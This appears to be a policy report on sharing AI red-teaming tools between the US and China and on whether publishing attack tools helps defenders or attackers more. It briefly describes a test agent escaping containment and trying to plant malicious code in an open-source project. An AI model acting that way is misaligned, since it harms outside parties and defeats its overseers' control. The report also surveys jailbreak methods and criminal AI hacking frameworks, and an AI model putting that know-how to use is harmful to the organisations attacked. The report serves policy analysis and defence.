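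Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Attack tools belong mostly to the harder areas, but a published harness is among the safer things to share within them. "Infrastructure" also includes shared supercomputers, which a partner could use to build a harmful system, and "evaluations" includes tests of a model's skill with weapons. The favourable judgement of Inspect and Moonshot therefore need not conflict with this ranking.

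Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. Finding out what data a model learned from is evaluation, whereas confirming a developer's claim that the model learned from a particular dataset is verification. Verification usually reveals less than evaluation, because both sides already know the claim. For attack simulation, a verifiable audit would be a useful form of verification. It would let China check that an American institute's published score was accurate, ideally without seeing the attacks.

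This rating describes the risk of cooperating, not how well the methods work. Bucknall and colleagues call formal proofs about AI systems "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents. Verification also has risks, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its security works, and a partner who helps design the checking method could build in a way to fake compliance.

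Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, mostly set down what all the parties already know, so writing them together reveals little. A common record of attack tests would be one such protocol. States do sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors doing this with telecommunications standards, but consider such misuse the exception.

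### Three precedents from arms control

Bucknall and colleagues draw on cases in which Cold War rivals, or their successors, cooperated on weapons, but software differs in important ways from the technology in each case.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for *permissive action links* with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing the designs benefited the Americans because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed them. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

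An attack tool is a poor match for a permissive action link, which can only prevent an explosion, because code that tests a model for weaknesses can also exploit them. The Soviet Union also had to build its own devices from the designs, while a downloaded harness works immediately. A sandbox that blocks internet access by default would be a closer match. The incident at AISI in July 2026 affected people outside the test, and an escaped Chinese agent could just as easily reach an American company. The United States would therefore benefit if Chinese testers used a good sandbox, even if it got nothing in return.

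In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to see whether they could check compliance with a treaty limit on the size of such tests. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

Comparing two institutes' scores on the same model is much like comparing two instruments' readings of the same explosion. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which an explosion cannot do. A developer could also present one version of a model for inspection and use another. A tester who obtains a model's weights can copy it perfectly, whereas the visiting scientists could not take the bomb with them. The Soviet and American teams also had an agreed limit to check, and no comparable limit exists for AI models.

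The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. Bucknall and colleagues use the treaty to show that states can agree in advance on how much an inspection will reveal.

For a model, the equivalent might be a fixed set of questions, with the visitor taking away only the final score. Open-ended access is harder to limit, because a visitor who can send enough queries may learn to imitate the model, whereas aerial photographs can't reproduce an airfield. If the host supplies the computer, as it may supply the aircraft, the visitor has to trust that the host hasn't tampered with it.

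Members of the Open Skies treaty could also withdraw from it. The United States did so in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and the flights between them stopped. A country that regrets publishing an attack tool can stop updating it, but can't take back the copies others already have.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese leaders first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the governments cooperate much less than researchers or companies do.

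In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

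Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence when it announced the same agreement in *Urgent* (2026).

The missing definition of an incident matters more than the wording. The White House didn't give one, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Suppose an agent in a Chinese test tries to insert malicious code into an American open-source project, and the maintainer rejects it. This is close to what happened at AISI, but it might not count as a national security threat because nobody was harmed. The new channel needs incident standards, which Bucknall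 and colleagues list among the protocols that rivals could write together. They say that such standards should specify which incidents to report, to whom and with what information.

Testing itself came up in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Under the framework, this exchange would count as work on protocols, and neither country would have to hand over a model.

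Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

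### What Chinese institutions want

The two governments disagree about where countries should make rules for AI. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global governance, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against any "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A UN body for testing models would therefore probably lack American support, but both governments accept direct talks.

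The ministry's statement doesn't cover attack tools or joint tests, so China's position on those has to be inferred from what its institutions do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think-tank under the industry ministry, has published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. China and about 30 other countries and international bodies contributed to the first international scientific report on AI safety. At an unofficial meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western academics singled out verification as a possible area for cooperation.

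American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author, though, and Bucknall and colleagues don't say how many of the joint papers concern red teaming.

Singapore's first red-teaming challenge came closer to a joint exercise, because Chinese experts helped test American models and an American non-profit helped organise it. The framework suggests this was possible because the challenge tested for stereotypes, which aren't state secrets, and because a third country was in charge.

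### How export rules treat published software

US export regulations generally don't apply to software that anyone can obtain without restriction, although some encryption software is an exception. An American laboratory can therefore put a harness on a public website without a licence, even if it knows people in China will download it. If the laboratory sends an unpublished attack set to a single Chinese institute, that can count as an export and may need a licence, depending on what the set contains and who receives it.

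Bucknall and colleagues describe further checks in guidelines for academics who work with partners in rival countries. Under these guidelines, academics should consider whether others could misuse the research, look for military links, and check partners' names against sanctions lists.

The law can make it easier to release a dangerous attack to everyone than to share it with one carefully vetted partner, even though sharing it only with that partner would be safer.

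China also restricts sharing. Under rules in force since September 2021, people who find an undisclosed security flaw in a network product may not share it with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A newly discovered weakness in the server software that runs a model would probably count as such a flaw, but it is unclear whether a jailbreak would.

Controls on chips are much stricter than those on published software. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This makes it harder to train large models but has little effect on running a published set of attacks, which takes far less computing power.

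### The case against cooperation

Mistrust is the most obvious obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes accusations of AI theft and fierce competition over models. Bessent said in an interview that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that America's best defence against them was to stay ahead. On this view, anything that helps Chinese laboratories is a mistake, possibly including better testing.

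This is a good reason to withhold elicitation methods and access to unreleased models, but a weak reason to avoid discussing tools that Chinese laboratories already have, such as Inspect. Americans also benefit if Chinese developers find a dangerous capability before publishing a model's weights, because anyone can use the model afterwards. Lim and Kok report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity, and on communication in a crisis.

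A harder objection is that the subjects rivals can safely test together may not be worth the effort. They can test for stereotypes without revealing much, but the tests most likely to prevent a catastrophe concern cyber-attacks and weapons, where both governments have the most to hide. Bucknall and colleagues don't resolve this, because they assess the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits.

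Rival states could address part of this problem by cooperating on containment. Rules on isolating agents, monitoring them during tests and reporting escapes would deal with a serious danger while exposing few secrets. AISI, for example, could publish the causes of its July incident without revealing any attacks.

Critics could also argue that talks create false confidence. A government might publicly endorse good testing practices while hiding its most capable models or giving inspectors a weaker version. A rival can check open-weight models by running the tests itself, but it can't check secret ones, at least until verification methods improve. It would therefore be unwise to relax its own defences because the other government reports a low attack success rate for a secret model.

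## Whether published attack tools help defenders or attackers more

Rival states can use each other's published attack tools without an agreement, but criminals can use them too. Since August 2026, attackers have broken into organisations around the world with free AI hacking software whose developers say they meant it for authorised testing. Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether publishing such tools does more good than harm, and these break-ins have made the question urgent for AI.

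Programs such as garak and PyRIT attack AI models to see whether they misbehave, while AI-driven penetration-testing frameworks use AI models to attack ordinary computer networks. The documented crimes described below involve the frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about tools that test models.

### The case for publishing

Publishing a tool lets more people look for faults, and different people find different faults. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues held, people broke scenarios that an automated search had not. Outsiders also need working attacks to check a developer's claims. Without such attacks, users would probably still believe the near-zero attack success rates first reported for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied.

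Free tools matter most to defenders with little money. A hospital or a small AI institute can run garak but can't hire a red team for a month. Restrictions can also hurt defenders more than attackers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, tried to investigate a live attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the investigators switched to an open model. Red Hat, which has a commercial interest in open-source software, argues that open tools keep essential defensive knowledge from being limited to a few companies.

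Attackers can often make their own tools. Padmakumar and colleagues built their attack generator from a small public model with safety training, so an attacker wouldn't need to start from an uncensored model. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, training the best version would have cost roughly $2,200, which would not deter a criminal group or an intelligence service.

### The case against

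Most attackers are not intelligence services, and a finished tool can give them abilities they would never have developed themselves. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, describes two of the new frameworks, ARTEX and Cairn. The user names a target and an objective, and AI agents plan the attack, look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and share what they learn. A research paper could describe the same idea without helping a reader who can't program.

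A developer also can't undo a release. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought a framework called CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and withdrew it two months later because attackers were using it. By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found independent copies still available. Instructions on the project's front page had limited its use to systems that users owned or had permission to test.

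The hardest objection to answer is that defenders gain much less from learning about a flaw if they can't fix it. In ordinary software, people usually justify publishing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) by saying that it pushes the manufacturer to fix the flaw. A flaw in a database program may take an afternoon to correct, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

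### Turning the dispute into a sum

A published attack tool can help defenders and attackers at once. Which side it helps more depends on how much attackers gain beyond what they already have, how many faults defenders find because of the release, how fast developers fix them, and how many systems stay unfixed.

For a single fault, suppose attackers already succeed *a* times a month, and the fault would stay open for *t* months if the tool remained secret. Publishing the tool multiplies the monthly attacks by *g* and divides the time to a fix by *s*:

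```
successful attacks if secret    = a × t
successful attacks if published = (g × a) × (t / s)
```

Publishing reduces the total only if *g* is smaller than *s*, that is, if it speeds up the fix by more than it speeds up the attacks. If defenders would have fixed the fault just as soon without publication, *s* is 1 and publishing can't reduce the total.

That last case is realistic, because researchers can report a fault privately. SANS describes a weakness that Check Point, a security company, found in one of OpenAI's sandboxes. Check Point told OpenAI privately, OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the weakness. The benefit of publishing tools should therefore include only faults that private reporting would have missed or that developers would have ignored.

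### Two hypothetical releases

All the numbers in these examples are invented. In the first, a company runs a model on its own servers. Attackers exploit a weakness in the model 20 times a month, and the company would take a year to discover the weakness on its own. Someone then publishes a tool that exploits it, and attacks rise to 100 a month. The company notices at once and fixes the weakness for every user within a month. Publication helped, because there were 100 successful attacks instead of the 240 there would have been over the year.

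In the second example, the model is open-weight, and thousands of businesses run their own copies in customer-service assistants. The numbers are the same, and the developer again produces a fixed version within a month. But 40 percent of the copies never receive it, because their operators have moved on to other work or don't know about the problem. There are 100 successful attacks in the first month and 40 in each of the other 11, for a total of 540, so publication more than doubles the harm.

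| Hypothetical case | Attacks in a year if secret | Attacks in a year if published |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed in one month | 240 | 100 |
| Hosted model, fixed in three months | 240 | 300 |
| Open-weight model, 40% of copies never fixed | 240 | 540 |
| Open-weight model, 10% of copies never fixed | 240 | 210 |

Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more can also vary within each type of model. For the hosted model, publication helps defenders more only if the developer finishes the fix within about 2.4 months. For the open-weight model, it does so only if fewer than about 13 percent of the copies stay unfixed.

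The model ignores the possibility that attackers might turn from the fixed copies to the unfixed ones, in which case the 540 could rise towards 1,200. On the other hand, stopping the count after a year makes secrecy look better than it is, because the neglected copies would be exposed anyway once the developer announced its own discovery. The model also treats every attack as equally bad, though one theft of medical records may matter more than a hundred rude chatbot replies.

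### Evidence from ordinary security

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) comes close to measuring *g* for conventional software. It uses data from 11 million Windows computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

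Supporters of openness can point to the ten months in which attackers knew about the flaws and defenders didn't, while opponents can point to the surge in attacks once the flaws were public. The study measures the effect of making a flaw public, which isn't quite the same as publishing working code to exploit it. It also counts failed attacks, and many of the later attacks presumably hit computers that had already been patched. Still, a fix would have to come very quickly to make up for a thousandfold increase in attacks.

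Criminals use published penetration-testing tools. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker planned to extract passwords from breached networks with Meterpreter, a part of Metasploit, and in the confirmed cases obtained complete databases of login credentials. The attacker also used a public port scanner and a public vulnerability scanner. AWS notes that finding these programs on a network doesn't prove a crime, because security professionals use them every day.

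Restricting a tool doesn't necessarily keep it from criminals. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its makers vet buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. In 2024, Europol announced that an international operation had taken down 593 internet addresses linked to such copies. Fortra, the owner, said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. A release may therefore be partly reversible, but this takes years of work by police, courts and companies. Intrusions may not have fallen by as much, since attackers have free alternatives. Some of those who used ARTEX in 2026, for example, installed open-source remote-control programs on their victims' machines.

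### What followed the 2023 attacks on language models

The best-known test of publishing a tool that attacks models came in July 2023, when Zou and others released the code for their gradient-based search. The search found strings on open models that, when added to a harmful request, also worked on closed models. They succeeded about 88 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 54 percent on GPT-4 and 2 percent on Claude 2. The researchers had warned the companies beforehand and argued that any determined team would have discovered the method.

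The release was very useful to defenders. The companies could block the published strings, and researchers soon proposed filters for gibberish text. HarmBench adopted the method as one of its standard attacks and used it to train a more resistant model. Without public code, much of this work would have been slower or impossible to compare.

But the underlying weakness remained. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still broke most of the defences they tried. Publication led to quick fixes for particular strings, but not for the kind of attack that used them.

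No public investigation seems to link a serious crime to the strings. That is weak evidence of safety, because a criminal who used one would leave few traces outside the model provider's logs. Criminals may also have had easier methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who tried to get round the safeguards of Google's Gemini by telling it to act as a security expert. Google calls this a simple technique, and it doesn't require a gradient-based search.

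### Confirmed crimes and warnings

Reports about the AI hacking frameworks mix investigated break-ins with forum gossip, counts of computers and predictions. Coverage of HexStrike AI, a free framework that connects AI models to more than 150 security tools, shows how one of these can end up reported as another.

In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were "attempting" to use HexStrike against newly disclosed flaws. According to SC Media, the evidence was discussion on criminal forums about using it against Citrix network equipment. Yet an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), described "real-world security breaches", so anyone counting incidents from the database would have counted unverified forum claims as breaches.

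The warning was premature but reasonable. By May 2026, Google had confirmed that a suspected China-linked group had used HexStrike and a similar framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not report that the group had breached either target.

The evidence on ARTEX is much stronger. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 other organisations that depended on those customers.

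Investigators have confirmed break-ins with other frameworks too. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at ten of them. Sabin reports that Google found hackers had also used Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, traced a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring a network to controlling it completely. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers another campaign.

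Most of these findings come from security companies, which sell protection against such attacks. That is a reason to doubt their forecasts more than their accounts of particular intrusions, which include details of the tools, dates and methods that others can check. A Palo Alto Networks executive's claim that the frameworks are "really hitting organizations hard" warrants more doubt than those accounts but less than the forecasts.

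Counts of exposed control panels are the weakest evidence of crime, although they attract the largest headlines. Each framework has a web console, and researchers can find the ones whose operators left them open to the internet:

| Who reported it | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Team Cymru, early 2026 | Addresses running CyberStrikeAI over five weeks | 21 |
| Lake, early November | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 |
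| Abdullahi, late November | Exposed instances of AI hacking tools | about 4,200 |
| The Hacker News, December | Addresses where an ARTEX console had appeared since June | 8,427 |

The figures come from Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026), and The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). They don't form a trend, because some count one tool and others count several, and the last is a running total that could count a console twice if it changed address. The true number of attackers could be lower than any of these figures, because researchers and legitimate red teams run some of the consoles (ThreatRoundup's *FBI*, 2026), or higher, because careful criminals will have hidden theirs.

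The developer of ARTEX took the code down on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). About 90 percent of the consoles first appeared after that date, so removing the code didn't stop the spread. It may have slowed it, though news coverage of the takedown may also have attracted new users. Copies, altered versions and a paid edition remained available.

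On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning about ARTEX to similar frameworks, which the bureau said attackers had used against government and law enforcement. ThreatRoundup notes that the announcement does not give the number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

### What the frameworks added

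A crime committed with a free tool isn't necessarily a crime that the tool caused. The attacker might have succeeded with something else.

Attackers gain most clearly in speed and scale. The FBI reports that some attackers who used ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Sabin reports that CrowdStrike saw one group use it to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Neither figure comes with a comparison to what the same people could do without ARTEX, but a small group could hardly have attacked 200 organisations by hand in that time. The attacks are noisy, so defenders may notice them more easily, but this helps only if they can react fast enough.

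The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. The attacker who broke into the 600 firewalls partly fits this description. AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium, and Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on a server that AWS had linked to the campaign. But the attacker got in through weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet, without exploiting any software flaw. Against well-protected systems, the attacker mostly failed and moved on. AI and free tools increased the scale of an attack that was already easy, and basic precautions would have stopped much of it.

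Assured (2026) reports that the same attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025 and within eight weeks had replaced it with a custom system, built largely by asking AI to write the code. If a person of modest skill can build a substitute in two months, withholding HexStrike might have delayed the campaign by about that long. It might have prevented the campaign altogether if the attacker learned from HexStrike how such a system works, but the evidence doesn't show which would have happened.

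In a different case, the AI did worse than its operator. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent had accidentally exposed them online. The agent on its own searched GitHub for popular exploits, looked up how many systems might be vulnerable and chose what to attack. It found three systems running a vulnerable version of one program, but their settings blocked the exploit. None of its recovered attempts succeeded. Working by hand, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

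This case supports both sides. Most of what the agent used came from public exploit code, which is what opponents of publication fear. But the code wasn't enough to break into systems with sensible settings, and one exploit the hacker had copied was a research demonstration that didn't work. The files date from spring 2026, and the confirmed ARTEX break-ins a few months later suggest that agents have improved since.

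### What a jailbreak tool adds

An attacker who wants to misuse a model can jailbreak a well-protected one or pick one that doesn't refuse. In September 2026, Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, businesses and governments, sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts meant to obtain help with cyber-attacks. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16 percent, and the best two for under 1 percent.

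Chance can't explain a gap of that size, since the margin of error on 44 percent of 1,849 is only about 2 points. Scale's method is a stronger reason for caution. Each test was a single message, so the results don't show what happens over a long conversation or when a model works as an agent, which Scale recommends testing. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, not whether the advice worked. Scale also sells this kind of testing to clients that include frontier laboratories, so it benefits if readers conclude that models differ greatly and need expert examination.

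University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. The FBI finds that attackers most often choose DeepSeek's models for their copies of ARTEX because the models are capable and cheap and show no obvious safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. The hacker whose files Unit 42 recovered had a ready-made jailbreaking module but still relied on DeepSeek for the automated attacks. The hacker also tried Western models, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked the requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

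So a jailbreak tool adds risk only to the extent that a jailbroken closed model helps an attacker more than an open model already does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open model can do 60 of the 100 things an attacker wants to do, and a jailbroken closed model can do those and 15 more. The jailbreak then adds only those 15. AISI found that the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills, which suggests that the difference is fairly small for ordinary cybercrime.

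It isn't zero, though. The attacker who broke into the 600 firewalls used at least two commercial AI services. Oathout and colleagues also cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Skilled attackers evidently sometimes find the better model worth the effort. A few months' lead also matters more when capabilities are growing quickly, and a jailbreak for a model with a new and dangerous ability could be very valuable until open models catch up. AISI notes that developers of open-weight models lack many of closed developers' means of detecting and stopping misuse, so the ability would be harder to deal with once an open model had it.

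The argument doesn't work for tools that automate prompt injection, because the attacker wants to take over an assistant that somebody else is using, and switching to a more permissive model doesn't help with that. A published injection tool may therefore add more risk than a published jailbreak tool, particularly when businesses run their own copies of a model and rarely update them. Injection tests are also among the most useful to defenders, who can limit what an assistant can do even when they can't repair the model. For these tools, as in the hypothetical examples, the speed of the response and the number of systems that are rarely updated matter most.

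### What nobody has measured

No study has shown how many attacks happened because someone published an AI attack tool. Investigators can learn which tool an intruder used, but not what the intruder would have done without it. Comparing attacks before and after the tools were published wouldn't be enough, because the models the tools run on improved as the tools spread.

The benefits are just as uncertain. The owners of tools such as Promptfoo publish numbers of users, not numbers of faults found and fixed. Usage is a poor measure of benefit, because a developer might ignore the results of nightly scans or prevent serious harm with a single one. No one has published typical figures for how long AI developers take to fix a weakness after a tool exposes it, or for how many copies of an open-weight model remain in use after a safer version comes out. Without those figures, the values of *g*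 and *s* for any real tool are guesses.

AI companies could narrow the gap for hosted models. They already keep records of the attacks they block, and they could check how many match a published tool in the months before and after its release. If few did, criminals were probably relying on other methods. If the number rose sharply, the companies could report how long it took to fall after they fixed the weakness.

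## Rules for what to publish and what to restrict

Nobody can yet calculate whether publishing a given attack tool will do more good than harm, but testers can usually publish some of their work and withhold the rest. An institute that has tested whether a model will help with cyber-attacks could release its testing software and the attacks' success rate immediately, send the working attacks only to the developer, and never release the model's most dangerous replies.

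### Deciding part by part

| Part | What publication gains | What it risks | Restriction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Others can run the same test and find bugs in it | Very little, since similar software is already public | None, except for access keys and details of private systems |
| Attack methods | Defenders can prepare for a whole family of attacks | Attackers learn the approach | General description now, working code after a fix |
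| Attack data | Others can repeat the test exactly | Ready-made attacks, and contamination of later models | Some items private, dangerous ones for vetted testers only |
| Successful transcripts | Others can see why an attack worked and rescore it | A working attack and a dangerous answer in one file | Edited excerpts for the public, full text for the developer and regulators |
| Scoring rules | Others can see what counted as success | Developers can tune a model to the judge | Publish, but remove any dangerous answers |
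| Results | Buyers and regulators can compare models | Attackers learn which model is weakest | Overall rates now, details of each failure after a fix |

A scoring rubric for a question about weapons may include the correct answer, which the model is supposed to withhold.

Transcripts are the hardest part to share and among the most useful, because an outsider needs them to notice that a judge model was wrong. The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses this difficulty by having companies share them only with the regulator. Signatories give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a judge's errors. If a judge had misread 10 percent of the replies,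 five random samples would include none of the errors about 59 percent of the time.

### Who gets to see what

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in July 2026. It recommends *selective disclosure*, which means publishing an evaluation's purpose, method and results while withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. Evaluators should be open by default and at least explain what the test was for, how they measured the result, which version and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any ties they have to the developer. They should consider withholding dangerous datasets, attack techniques, and test items that could end up in training data. If they withhold a dataset, they should still describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples.

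The guidance distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer. After a jailbreak test, for instance, the public might get the success rate and the general type of attack, while the developer gets the exact prompts.

Much depends on the evaluator's judgement. The guidance doesn't explain how to decide whether a recipient is trustworthy, and it describes how much test data to withhold as an open question. An evaluator could also cite safety to hide a badly designed test. To guard against this, another institute could inspect the withheld material and publish its opinion.

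Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, approaches the problem from the position of Britain and the United States, which are home to leading AI companies and so have the most to lose. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks whether sharing it with the Network would build trust, skills or agreement, whether it contains company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or build more dangerous models. The answers lead to this provisional sorting:

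| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results once a model is on the market |
| Withhold from the Network for now | Test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

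Britain or the United States might still share items from the last row with a close ally. Thurnherr worries that companies cooperating voluntarily would stop if an institute spread their secrets.

The two proposals differ on how far to trust the Network. The Canadian guidance names the Network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to send them detailed evaluation methods, which include elicitation techniques that could aid misuse. Canada, which has no documented model runs in the joint tests, probably gains more from wide sharing than Britain does. Thurnherr's caution seems right for elicitation methods, which may work on many future models. The Canadian approach suits jailbreaks better, since a jailbreak is much less useful to attackers once developers have blocked it.

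### Between publishing and secrecy

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes. This can work quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and published a general account less than three weeks after the problem became urgent. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

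Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because the US government had restricted the model, but other developers may not respond at all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported by email to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025. The jailbreak worked across many kinds of harmful request, including one about a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. According to the article, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also cites a case in which even major providers were slow to respond. A developer that ignores reports has little reason to act unless the finder can eventually publish.

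*Vetted access* means that the owner of restricted material checks applicants and has them sign a contract before giving them access. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks, researchers apply, wait for an invitation and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements can silence people long after the danger has passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent.

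Stricter terms aren't always necessary. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without such an agreement, and lets researchers warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Safety may also be a reason, since instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. That danger justifies keeping the instructions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential permanently but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

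A test's owner can protect it from contamination by keeping some items private, as AgentHarm did with 30 percent of its tasks. The Canadian guidance warns that withholding a few items isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. But the more the owner withholds, the less outsiders can check. Private items also reach the developer's servers whenever someone tests a closed model. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to train on independent evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, but an evaluator would find it hard to tell whether a company had kept that promise.

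*Delayed release* means the finder agrees to keep a flaw secret until a fixed date. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, mentions a 14-day maximum on mailing lists where open-source developers share undisclosed flaws. An owner can also tie the release to a defensive tool. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for AI flaws, made its report *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "End-of-Response Override" Tactic* public because it had released a matching test for garak and PyRIT. For another report, 0DIN gives only customers the full prompts and early access.

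A delay helps only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. Jacob Bachmeyer, whom Lang (2026) quotes in the same mailing-list discussion, agreed with a suggestion to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find. If that is right, long delays will protect less as more people get capable models.

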